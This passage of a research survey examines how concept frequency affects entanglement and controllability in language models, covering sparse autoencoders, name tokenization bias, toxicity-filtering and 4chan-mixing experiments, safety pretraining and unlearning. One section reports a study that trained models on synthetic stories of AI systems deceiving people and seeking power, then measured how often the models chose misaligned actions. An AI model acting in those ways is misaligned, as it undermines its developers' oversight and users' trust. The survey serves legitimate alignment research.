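A model can recall facts correctly even when a linear map fits the relation poorly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, though causality for this relation was only 44% and each star had appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. The model must have retrieved many of these answers in a way that no single linear map captures.

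Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to estimate, from measurements of the linear maps, how often an object appeared in the language model's training data. For relations left out of the regression's training, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. A regression given only the language model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer did little better than guessing the average. Some errors were still huge, such as overestimating the frequency of the constellation Boötes in GPT-J's training data by a factor of 346 when using the linear-map measurements.

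These results don't measure entanglement, because a relation may or may not rely on directions that overlap with another relation's, however good its map is. A low causality score predicts that an edit will fail to change the answer it was meant to change, which is a different control problem from collateral damage.

Merullo and colleagues also left out social associations, such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". They did examine eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, and found a correlation of only 0.42. They suspect that their counts were less accurate here, since a model can learn what a historian is from text that doesn't contain the phrase they searched for. Any attempt to count aggression or bias would have the same problem. The thresholds don't carry over to names either, because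 a name that appears 13,000 times in a corpus might appear beside any particular trait only a few times.

### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

When a researcher cannot find a clean direction for a rare concept, the model may not have one, or the tool may have failed to detect it. A developer might need to train the model further if the direction doesn't exist, but a better tool would be enough if it does.

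Work on sparse autoencoders illustrates the second possibility. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, x₀ is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the average reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most of the f's at zero. A concept that appears in one token out of a million barely affects this average, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to have no direction for it, even if the language model represents it perfectly.

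Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite earlier work on very large autoencoders that had directions for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops. That work suggested that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of a billion directions.

As an alternative, Muhamed and colleagues specialised an existing autoencoder with 16,384 directions, built for Google's Gemma-2b. They started with a small sample of physics text, searched a general web corpus for similar passages, and trained the autoencoder further on the 13.9 million tokens they collected. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole corpus. They then listed the ten tokens that each direction most strongly promotes and checked how many of the tokens in a set of physics papers appeared on any list. The specialised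 autoencoder's lists included a significantly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, and a similar experiment with toxic text gave similar results. The language model was the same throughout, so it must have held at least some information about these rare terms that the general autoencoder missed. However, a token's place on a top-ten list is weak evidence that the direction represents the corresponding concept.

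They also tried a training loss that gives more weight to the worst errors. For N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ))

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose that 99 common examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 3. The average is 1.02, so the rare example barely affects it. With t = 5, the result is about 2.08, and lowering it depends mostly on improving the rare example. Muhamed and colleagues found that this method helped detect rare concepts but made control over each one somewhat less precise. A developer may therefore need one tool to detect a rare concept and another to suppress it.

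In another test, a specialised autoencoder helped remove gender information from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses, and accuracy rose by 12.5% for the group on which the classifier did worst. Because gender is a common concept, this gain shows the benefit of fitting the autoencoder to the subject matter but is little evidence about the effect of rarity.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of everyday scenes and photographs of birds that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as belly colour. For each attribute, they looked for the direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, or small group of directions, that best matched the human labels. These directions matched the labels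 much less well than linear probes on the same activations did. The attributes were therefore linearly available in the activations, but the autoencoders recovered only part of this information.

Klotz and colleagues give only one example as evidence on rarity. For birds with purple underparts, none of the four images that most strongly activated the matching directions showed the attribute, which they blame on the small number of such birds. They trained the autoencoders on these bird photographs, so the attribute was rare in the autoencoders' training data, but it may not have been rare in the vision models' training data.

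Other failures could easily be mistaken for entanglement. The direction that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. Anyone computing cosines from this direction would conclude that balls and tennis overlap in the vision model, although the autoencoder may have merged them itself. Using a larger dictionary does not reliably fix this. The researchers edited images to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched directions responded. With one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better over most of the range tested, but beyond a fairly small size their directions responded less and less reliably to the edits.

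Some failures with rare concepts do seem to lie in the model. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared how strongly concepts appear in natural images and in the output of four image generators. Concepts that were rare in the natural images tended to show larger discrepancies. The autoencoder had found a direction for each concept, but the generators still failed to reproduce the rare ones properly. The comparison covers only the generators' output, so it doesn't show how they represent those concepts internally.

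For vision, Klotz and colleagues compared an autoencoder with probes trained on plenty of labelled examples. The same comparison is needed for rare concepts in language models. If the probe succeeds where the autoencoder fails, the autoencoder is at fault. If both fail, the model may lack a direction for the concept, or it may store the information non-linearly, as OLMo-7B seems to do with constellations.

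### Rare tokens and names

Before large language models, researchers had noticed that rare words have unusual vectors. Gong and colleagues (2018), whose work Wolfe and Caliskan summarise, found that rare and common words occupied separate regions of the embedding space, both in word vectors and in translation models. A rare word could lie far from a common word with nearly the same meaning.

The loss used to train language models can produce this separation. At each position, the model compares its activation h with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. Training then moves the correct next token's output vector towards h and every other token's vector away from h, by a step proportional to −p h, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A very rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its steps are away from the current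 activation. Activations usually have a large component in common, so the output vectors of rare tokens all drift in roughly the same direction, whatever the tokens mean.

This would increase the cosines between rare tokens for reasons other than limited capacity or co-occurrence. Such overlap may be fairly harmless, since subtracting the shared component removes it. Wolfe and Caliskan describe another study, Mu and Viswanath (2018), which found that removing frequency-related directions from word vectors improved their performance on word-similarity tests. The finding gives the first link only limited support, because it concerns single-token vectors, while a concept such as aggression depends on activations in later layers.

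Frequency also affects those later activations. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They found that the representations of frequent and infrequent words differed significantly in their geometry, which distorted measures of similarity. A difference in cosine between rare and common words may therefore partly reflect this distortion, and a fair test of the first link would have to correct for it.

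Wolfe and Caliskan measured how much a name's activations vary between sentences in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name "Taylor", replaced it with each of 3,757 names in turn, and calculated the average cosine between each name's activations in different sentences. Rare names had higher averages, so their activations depended less on the surrounding sentence. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and its average cosine was between −0.52 and −0.76, depending on the model and layer.

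They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they appeared during training. This explanation relied on a second result, that the models changed their representations of rare names more between the first layer and later ones. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew that result after finding a programming error. After the correction, frequency no longer correlated significantly with this change. The finding about context still stands, but overfitting is now only one possible explanation for it.

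Frequency is also confounded with tokenization, because tokenizers usually keep common names whole and split rare ones into pieces. The representations of split names varied less with context. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine between representations of the same name in different contexts was 0.97 for split names and 0.81 for whole names. Because this measure compares each name only with itself, it doesn't show whether rare names overlap more with one another or with other concepts.

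A separate test in the same study comes closer to measuring overlap. For names from racial minorities, the researchers compared each name's cosines with pleasant and unpleasant words. In BERT, rarer names were closer to the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. This would fit the first link, but the correlation disappeared with a shorter word list and was near zero in GPT-2 with both lists. For female names in BERT, by contrast, common names were more strongly associated with family than with career (a correlation of −0.55), so seeing a name more often in training seems to have strengthened the stereotype. GPT-2 and T5 showed almost no effect for female names.

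Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all of them. Among the more common names, at equal length and frequency in the register, Black and Hispanic names had less than half the odds of white names of being a single token in at least one tokenizer, and male names had more than three times the odds of female names.

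The researchers then formed 200 pairs of names, each with one name that tokenizers keep whole and one that they split. The names in each pair came from the same racial and gender group and had similar length and frequency. The researchers placed the names in prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending, and read the model's probabilities for relevant adjectives at an intermediate layer. In the fellowship prompts, "excellent" counted as +5, "promising" as about +0.9 and "lacking" as about −3.1, and a name's score was the sum of these values, each weighted by the adjective's probability. Whole and split names received systematically different scores in all eight demographic groups, and the difference also appeared in names outside the original sample.

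A study that compares common names with rare ones will therefore also compare single-token names with names split into several tokens, unless it matches them on tokenization. Matching names by frequency is also imperfect, because the voter register gives a name's frequency among Florida voters, and its frequency in the training text is unknown. Since developers build tokenizers from text, a name that gets its own token probably appeared more often in that text. The effect of tokenization could therefore partly be an effect of training frequency.

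It is also unclear how much these internal differences affect a model's decisions. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between pairs of names. The models tended to favour more popular names, but popularity mattered less than gender, age or the order of the names, and the number of tokens in a name did not seem to matter.

### What else differs between rare and common concepts

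None of these studies plots each concept's largest absolute cosine against its frequency in the training data, which would directly test the first link on a finished model. The result would be hard to interpret, because rare concepts also differ from common ones in other ways.

Some concepts are probably harder to learn. To name a star's constellation, a model has to connect many obscure names with other obscure names, while countries and their largest cities come up in all kinds of writing. Other concepts are more abstract or more varied. Pronouns and a limited set of nouns mark gender, but aggression can be a threat, a slur or a polite remark with a cruel implication. A single direction for aggression has to average over these forms, so it might be less clean than the direction for gender even if both concepts were equally common.

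Concepts also differ in the contexts in which they appear. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that models associate some first names with one famous person, so continuations of "Donald is a" differed greatly from those for other names and were often unusually negative. In C4, Dodge and colleagues found that paragraphs containing "Arab" had about half as many words in total as those containing "Jewish", and a smaller share of their emotional words were positive (66% compared with 73%). If a model's direction for "Arab" overlapped more with negative sentiment, the cause could be the word's lower frequency, its more negative contexts, or both.

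A very common concept can have a usable direction, as one would expect, and still overlap substantially with other concepts. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, derived a gender direction in four language models from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he". In Llama-3.1-8B, the reading along this direction predicted the gender of first names with 75% accuracy, the same as the entire activation. But the reading shifted when an occupation was mentioned, with "nurse" making a name more feminine and "comedian" making it more masculine.

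The training checkpoints that Merullo and colleagues used partly address these problems. A relation is equally abstract and varied at every stage of training, so comparing it with itself as its count grows removes some of the differences between relations. But the rest of the model also improves over the same period, which might partly explain a better map. The researchers drew no conclusion about cause because that would have required training new models on altered data, which was too expensive.

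## Controlled pretraining: adding or removing data about a concept

Other groups have trained models from scratch on altered data. They usually train several on datasets that differ mainly in how much text they contain about one subject, then compare the results.

Many developers filter harmful text out of their training data, and if the claim about rare concepts is right, this filtering has a hidden drawback. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content from a new model's corpus and mentions plans for filters aimed at individual harms.

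### Toxicity, aggression and early filtering experiments

Most of these experiments concern toxicity, which researchers usually measure with Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on online forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and negative remarks about identity groups (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*).

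Toxicity in this sense only partly overlaps with aggression. Threats and insults are both toxic and aggressive, but friendly swearing can also get a high toxicity score, and a politely worded humiliation may get a low one even though it is aggressive. Evidence about toxicity therefore applies mainly to open aggression.

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. For some, they removed every document in C4 that scored above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold left 61% of the data. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even though the researchers had fine-tuned every model on the identification tasks. Models trained with a reverse filter, which removed the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores, identified toxic text best on every dataset.

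The strictest filter also lowered performance on unrelated question answering by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller training set may be responsible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the reverse filter also shrank the training set but raised performance by 1.7%. Toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality, so a toxicity filter also removes a lot of well-written prose.

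Longpre and colleagues provided early evidence that filtering weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity. But they did not examine the models' internal representations or test how easily a developer could make each model less toxic after pretraining.

### Adding 4chan posts to the training data

Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum. The posts came from a politics board that *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and obscene remarks. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the researchers trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture. C4 served as the clean text, although its blocklist misses some hateful passages.

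The amount of C4 stayed the same, so any harm from the 4chan posts could not be due to a loss of clean text. But the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with the most toxic data also trained on about 28% more text. All of these models were small by current standards, and their training sets were about a hundredth the size of the 2 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models that Merullo and colleagues studied.

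The 4chan posts did little harm to general ability. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% with a 20% share and 31.4% with a 25% share. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share rose.

Li and colleagues then looked for toxicity inside the models by training a probe on each attention head. An attention head is a part of a layer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and these models had 384 of them. The probes classified 8,960 statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated remarks about 13 demographic groups, such as ethnic and sexual minorities. People had rated these remarks for toxicity. Each probe was trained on 80% of the statements and tested on the rest.

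They compared only the two extremes, the models with 0% and 25% 4chan text. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with the 4chan text (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also had especially accurate probes. This could matter more than the average, because their steering method acts on only a few of the best heads.

A second test used the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the other. This fits the probe results, but the numbers are small and many of the tokens are meaningless word fragments.

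### Steering the clean and mixed models

The main method of control was inference-time intervention, a form of steering that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads while the model writes. Some of the same researchers introduced it in 2023 to make models more truthful. In that original version, the output h of each selected head becomes

h + α σ θ

Here θ is the head's direction for the desired property, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is the intervention strength. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads away from toxicity at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong.

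They tested each model on 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished passages chosen to elicit toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, the researchers recorded each model's loss on ordinary web text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a typical probability of 7.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.23 corresponds to 4.0%.

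The table compares the clean model with the model whose pretraining data was 10% 4chan text, the mixture that worked best under steering. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
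| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the mixed model was the more toxic of the two on both tests. Weak steering reversed the order and raised each model's loss by only 0.03.

A fair comparison has to hold the loss roughly equal, since damaging any model enough makes it less toxic. The mixed model is clearly better on Toxigen, where it reached a score of 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only got down to 19.82 at a loss of 2.88.

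The mixed model's advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts is smaller and depends on the amount of steering. At a loss of 2.65, the mixed model scores 20.09, while interpolating between the clean model's results gives about 24. The gap nearly closes at higher losses, where the mixed model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.33 at 2.88.

The choice of data may explain why the two tests differ. Toxigen consists of statements about minorities, who are a frequent target of posts on the 4chan board. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on Toxigen. If they steered along the directions from those probes, their method was better suited to Toxigen than to the more varied passages in Real Toxicity Prompts.

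Stronger steering raised the mixed model's loss more than the clean model's, by 0.23 compared with 0.12 at medium strength and by 0.61 compared with 0.28 at full strength. If toxicity overlaps less with other concepts in the mixed model, the second link predicts the opposite for steps of equal size. But the steps may not have been equal. If the mixed model's activations vary more along the toxicity direction, σ is larger, and the same α moves them further. A comparison at equal step sizes would be more informative.

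Loss on web text is also a limited measure of side effects. A steered model might predict ordinary text well but fail to recognise an insult or explain why a slur is offensive, and the second link concerns this kind of related understanding. The experiments tested whether the models could detect toxicity before steering, but not during it.

### Other methods of control and the limit at 10%

Li and colleagues also tried three methods that don't rely on a concept direction. The simplest was to prompt the model to use respectful and unbiased language. On Real Toxicity Prompts, this barely changed the clean model's score (from 31.15 to 31.00) but cut the mixed model's from 46.08 to 24.84, with no increase in loss.

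Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data only slightly improved the results of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of good answers. After fine-tuning, the Toxigen score was 39.27 for the model pretrained on clean data and 37.62 for the model pretrained with 10% toxic data.

The difference was much larger after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After this training, the clean model scored 38.86 on Toxigen and the mixed model scored 27.45. On Real Toxicity Prompts, they scored 29.67 and 13.02, with nearly the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). The mixed model did better on this second test with preference training than with medium steering, and its loss was lower.

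These results show that the practical finding holds more generally, but they don't make entanglement a more likely explanation for it. Prompting doesn't push activations along an extracted direction, so a noisy or overlapping direction can't explain why the prompt failed on the clean model. Perhaps a model that has seen plenty of both kinds of text learns to tell them apart, and can then produce whichever kind the prompt or further training calls for.

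Toxicity under steering fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, toxicity also fell and then rose, with the turn at 10% or 15% depending on the test. The models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving beyond this point, so better detection did not guarantee better control. The additional posts may also have strengthened the models' tendency to write like them, which eventually outweighed the benefit. Li and colleagues recommend finding the right share by experiment and do not present 10% as a general rule.

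### Did the overlap actually fall?

Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity became less entangled as its share of the data grew. They calculated the overlap between concepts in their toy experiment, but for the OLMo models they inferred it from probe accuracy, which is a different quantity.

Suppose a model represents toxicity along a fixed direction in its activations, and toxic and non-toxic texts differ by two standard deviations along it. If both kinds are equally common and the activations are normally distributed, a probe that reads this direction can classify 84% of texts correctly. If more training data doubles this separation, accuracy rises to 98%, but the direction's cosines with all other concept directions stay the same. The higher accuracy in the OLMo models could likewise reflect greater separation along the toxicity direction, with no change in its overlap with other concepts.

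The probe comparison also used the model with 25% toxic data, while the best steering results came from the one with 10%. A direct test would take the toxicity direction from the model trained on each of the six mixtures and compute its cosine similarity with the directions for a fixed list of other concepts. If the largest cosine fell as the toxic share grew, and the side effects of steering fell with it, the links from more toxic data to less entanglement, and from less entanglement to fewer side effects, would be much better supported.

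Longer training could also partly explain the mixed models' more accurate probes and better response to steering, because these models saw additional text and the check at equal numbers of tokens covers only MMLU. Adding the same number of harmless forum posts to another model's training data would help rule this out. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a control of this kind for a different question. Removing all toxic sentences, 3.39% of a small training corpus, significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself must have mattered.

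The 4chan posts also differ from C4 in slang, format and subject matter, and almost all the toxic text in the mixture came from them. A model could therefore learn the style of 4chan as a whole, and steering could then remove that style fairly cleanly. Toxic remarks scattered through ordinary web pages might be harder to isolate, even if they were just as frequent. The experiment is good evidence that adding some toxic text to the pretraining data can make a small model easier to detoxify, but weak evidence that lower overlap is the reason.

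### Filtering and compliance with harmful requests

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar drawback of filtering in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They defined harmful content more broadly, to include fraud, hacking and physical danger as well as harassment. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained one model only on documents that scored 0. After pretraining, they taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained it on mathematics problems, because even harmless training like this often weakens a model's refusals.

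The model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. However, the difference is only five percentage points, and some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

Harmful subjects were also useful in rewritten form. When the researchers added mildly harmful documents rewritten to explain the subject and its dangers, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about ethics reduced it to 20.0%. These additions also taught the models how to behave, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that harmful concepts became less entangled.

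The researchers also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only after pretraining. Labeling harmful text throughout pretraining thus seems to give developers more reliable control than adding the label later.

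Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied the timing of these measures. The two papers share several authors, so the later one is not an independent replication. The models were pretrained on 600 billion tokens. Some were trained on rewritten harmful text and refusals from the start, others on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and others on only safe text throughout. Under ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe.

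Sam and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. The earlier a model had encountered the rewritten material, the better the probes worked, especially if the material carried the marker. But under ordinary sampling, models that began with a period of safe text were safer than those with the most accurate probes. Introducing the rewritten material earliest worked best only with the search procedure that uses the marker. Accurate probes may therefore predict good control mainly when the control method relies on the same distinction, which is another reason not to treat probe accuracy as a general measure of how controllable a concept is.

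### Removing a body of knowledge

Filtering has been more successful against hazardous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter used a keyword list and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. The filtered models scored close to chance on a test of the subject that did not show them all the answer options at once, without any apparent loss of general ability. The knowledge was also hard to restore by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

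The filtered models could still use hazardous information if it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added circuit breaking, which trains a model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones while preserving its activations on harmless text. This made the models worse at using hazardous information in the prompt, but an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt still succeeded.

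Combining filtering with circuit breaking helps test the claim that rare concepts are more entangled. If filtering had left hazardous biology more entangled with other subjects, circuit breaking should have harmed those subjects more in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found that using both methods improved resistance to several attacks, with comparable performance on the other evaluations, and making this subject rare did not noticeably increase the side effects of suppressing it. However, they did not measure overlap, and broad tests of knowledge could miss damage to a narrow neighbouring subject.

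Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how the filtering method affects later control. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One method removed whole documents. Token removal replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder, while loss masking left them in the model's input. Neither of these two methods trained the model to predict the tokens at those positions.

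Filtering individual tokens removed more medical knowledge than filtering whole documents, for the same loss of related biology. For the largest models, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power of a token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, and about 1/30 of that of a document-filtered model.

The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

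Rarity alone can't explain the side effect seen after document filtering. Filtering made medicine rare in the training data, and when the model was then trained to refuse medical questions, it also refused unrelated ones, as the claim predicts. But token removal took away even more medical knowledge without causing this problem, so the form in which the remaining medical text appeared must also have mattered.

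Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training was easy after token removal because the model only had to distinguish tokens it had learned to predict from tokens it had not. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. However, the probes on the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text.

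This result resembles the toy networks in which rare concepts overlapped mainly with one another, though Rathi and Radford measured probe accuracy, not cosines. The result also means that a developer could train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would probably struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

### Knowledge and manner of speaking

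O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for the apparent conflict between these results and those on toxicity. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small set of documents. If a filter removes them, the model can't produce the knowledge, whatever a user asks. Toxicity is a tendency to speak in a certain way. A model can compose an insult from common words and what it has learned about people, so a filter reduces the tendency but doesn't eliminate it. The developer still has to suppress what remains, and the model's ability to recognise toxicity may help.

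Rathi and Radford also point out that, after filtering, the model has hardly learned to predict medical terms, so those terms stand out. Toxic remarks don't stand out in the same way because they consist largely of words the model knows well from other contexts. *Bad* data may help in this case by supplying the missing contrast.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports poor results from applying to toxicity a method similar to one designed for removing knowledge. The paper attributes this to toxicity being spread across many layers, and introduces an objective that acts on several layers at once. If this explanation is right, the two kinds of concept also differ in where the model represents them, and measuring overlap at a single layer could miss much of what matters for toxicity.

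The distinction is still a hypothesis, because no study has varied both kinds of content in the same models. The studies also measure different things: those on knowledge mostly measure whether the model lacks information, and those on toxicity measure how it behaves after attempts to control it. Even for toxicity, reducing the influence of toxic content during training can work well. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that identifies the tokens most responsible for toxic behaviour and suppresses their effect on training. It reduced toxicity by a factor of up to ten compared with untreated models, and up to three compared with methods such as preference training.

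Rewriting the text is another option. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) used a language model to rewrite toxic passages while preserving their meaning. With the rewritten corpus, the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Neither study provides evidence on whether the remaining toxicity became easier or harder to suppress by steering, so both are compatible with Li and colleagues' results. They do show that a model can be made less toxic without adding toxic text.

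### A larger experiment on misaligned AI

The closest parallel to the 4chan experiment in a larger model is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied how text about AI systems affects a model's own behaviour. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

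Before further training, the model trained on added misaligned documents chose the misaligned action in 51% of scenarios resembling them, compared with 45% for the model trained on ordinary data. On scenarios from a separate set of sources, both models chose it 40% of the time. After all the models received the same training in following instructions and preferring good answers, the model trained on the added documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the unwanted behaviour easier to target later, as Li and colleagues propose for toxicity.

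This is the same reversal that Li and colleagues found, but in a model several times larger, trained on over twenty times as much text. Tice and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their result does not show whether the concept of a misaligned AI became less entangled. The added documents also explained why the AI in the story rejected the other option, which may have taught the model the difference between good and bad behaviour more directly than 4chan posts would.

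The reversal did not always occur. Tice and colleagues describe other ways of adding misaligned text that made models worse even after the later training. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding stories about AI systems that behave well was the most effective change. It reduced the rate to 9%, and the rate stayed at about that level after the later training. This did not require making examples of bad behaviour more common.

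## Unlearning experiments: changing entanglement and measuring the damage

The pretraining experiments left open whether overlap causes side effects. To test this, researchers need to suppress the same subject in models that learned from the same data but whose representations overlap by different amounts. Unlearning suits this test because researchers can choose which knowledge to remove and measure the damage to everything else.

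### The trade-off between forgetting and retaining

Unlearning methods usually work with two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, describe unlearning as further training on a combined loss:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. In gradient ascent, for example, this term is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed. The second term is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and α sets its weight.

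Stronger unlearning settings remove more knowledge but usually do more damage, so the result of a single setting is hard to interpret. Researchers try several settings and plot the rise in retain loss against the rise in forget loss. The best settings form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which less damage always means less forgetting. Researchers plot this curve for each model so they can compare the damage at the same amount of forgetting.

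Unlearning tends to do the most damage close to its target. *TOFU* (2024) is a benchmark in which models unlearn made-up facts. As Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of these facts, its answers got worse on all four test sets, and fastest on the material closest to the forgotten facts. Answers about real authors also got worse, but less so. *TOFU* calls this pattern knowledge entanglement. The results show that answers about similar subjects get worse together, but not that overlap inside the model is the reason.

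### Changing the data or the algorithm

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured the overlap directly, though in image classifiers. They compared the activations of the retain set R and the forget set S just before each network's final layer:

entanglement score = (spread of R + spread of S) / ½(d_R² + d_S²)

A set's spread is the mean squared distance of its activations from their average. The distances from each set's average to the average of all the training images are d_R and d_S. If both spreads and both distances are 1, the score is 2. If the distances shrink to 0.1, the score rises to 200. Unlike a cosine, the score describes how much two groups of examples intermingle.

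For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers built forget sets of 3,000 images with average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They compared each unlearned network with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Their measure of success is 1 if the two networks are equally accurate on the forget set, the retain set and new images, and falls as the accuracies diverge. All eight methods were less successful on the most entangled forget set than on the least entangled one. Success fell from 0.94 to 0.80 for a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

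But it also fell from 0.94 to 0.76 for the original network, which had undergone no unlearning. The forget sets contained different images, and the most entangled set was harder to classify: the retrained networks got only 77% of it right, compared with 95% of the least entangled set. Its images also had higher memorization scores (0.39 compared with 0.08), meaning that the network depended more on having seen those particular images in training.

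The evidence of collateral damage in this experiment is mixed. One method, SalUn, had 91% accuracy on the retain set when the forget set was the least entangled, but almost 100% when it was the most entangled. Its overall score fell because it removed too much, leaving 41% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 77% after retraining. For four of the eight methods, accuracy on new images dropped by 3 to 7 percentage points as entanglement rose. Some of this drop may be due to overlap, but the experiment's design can't separate the effect of overlap from that of image difficulty.

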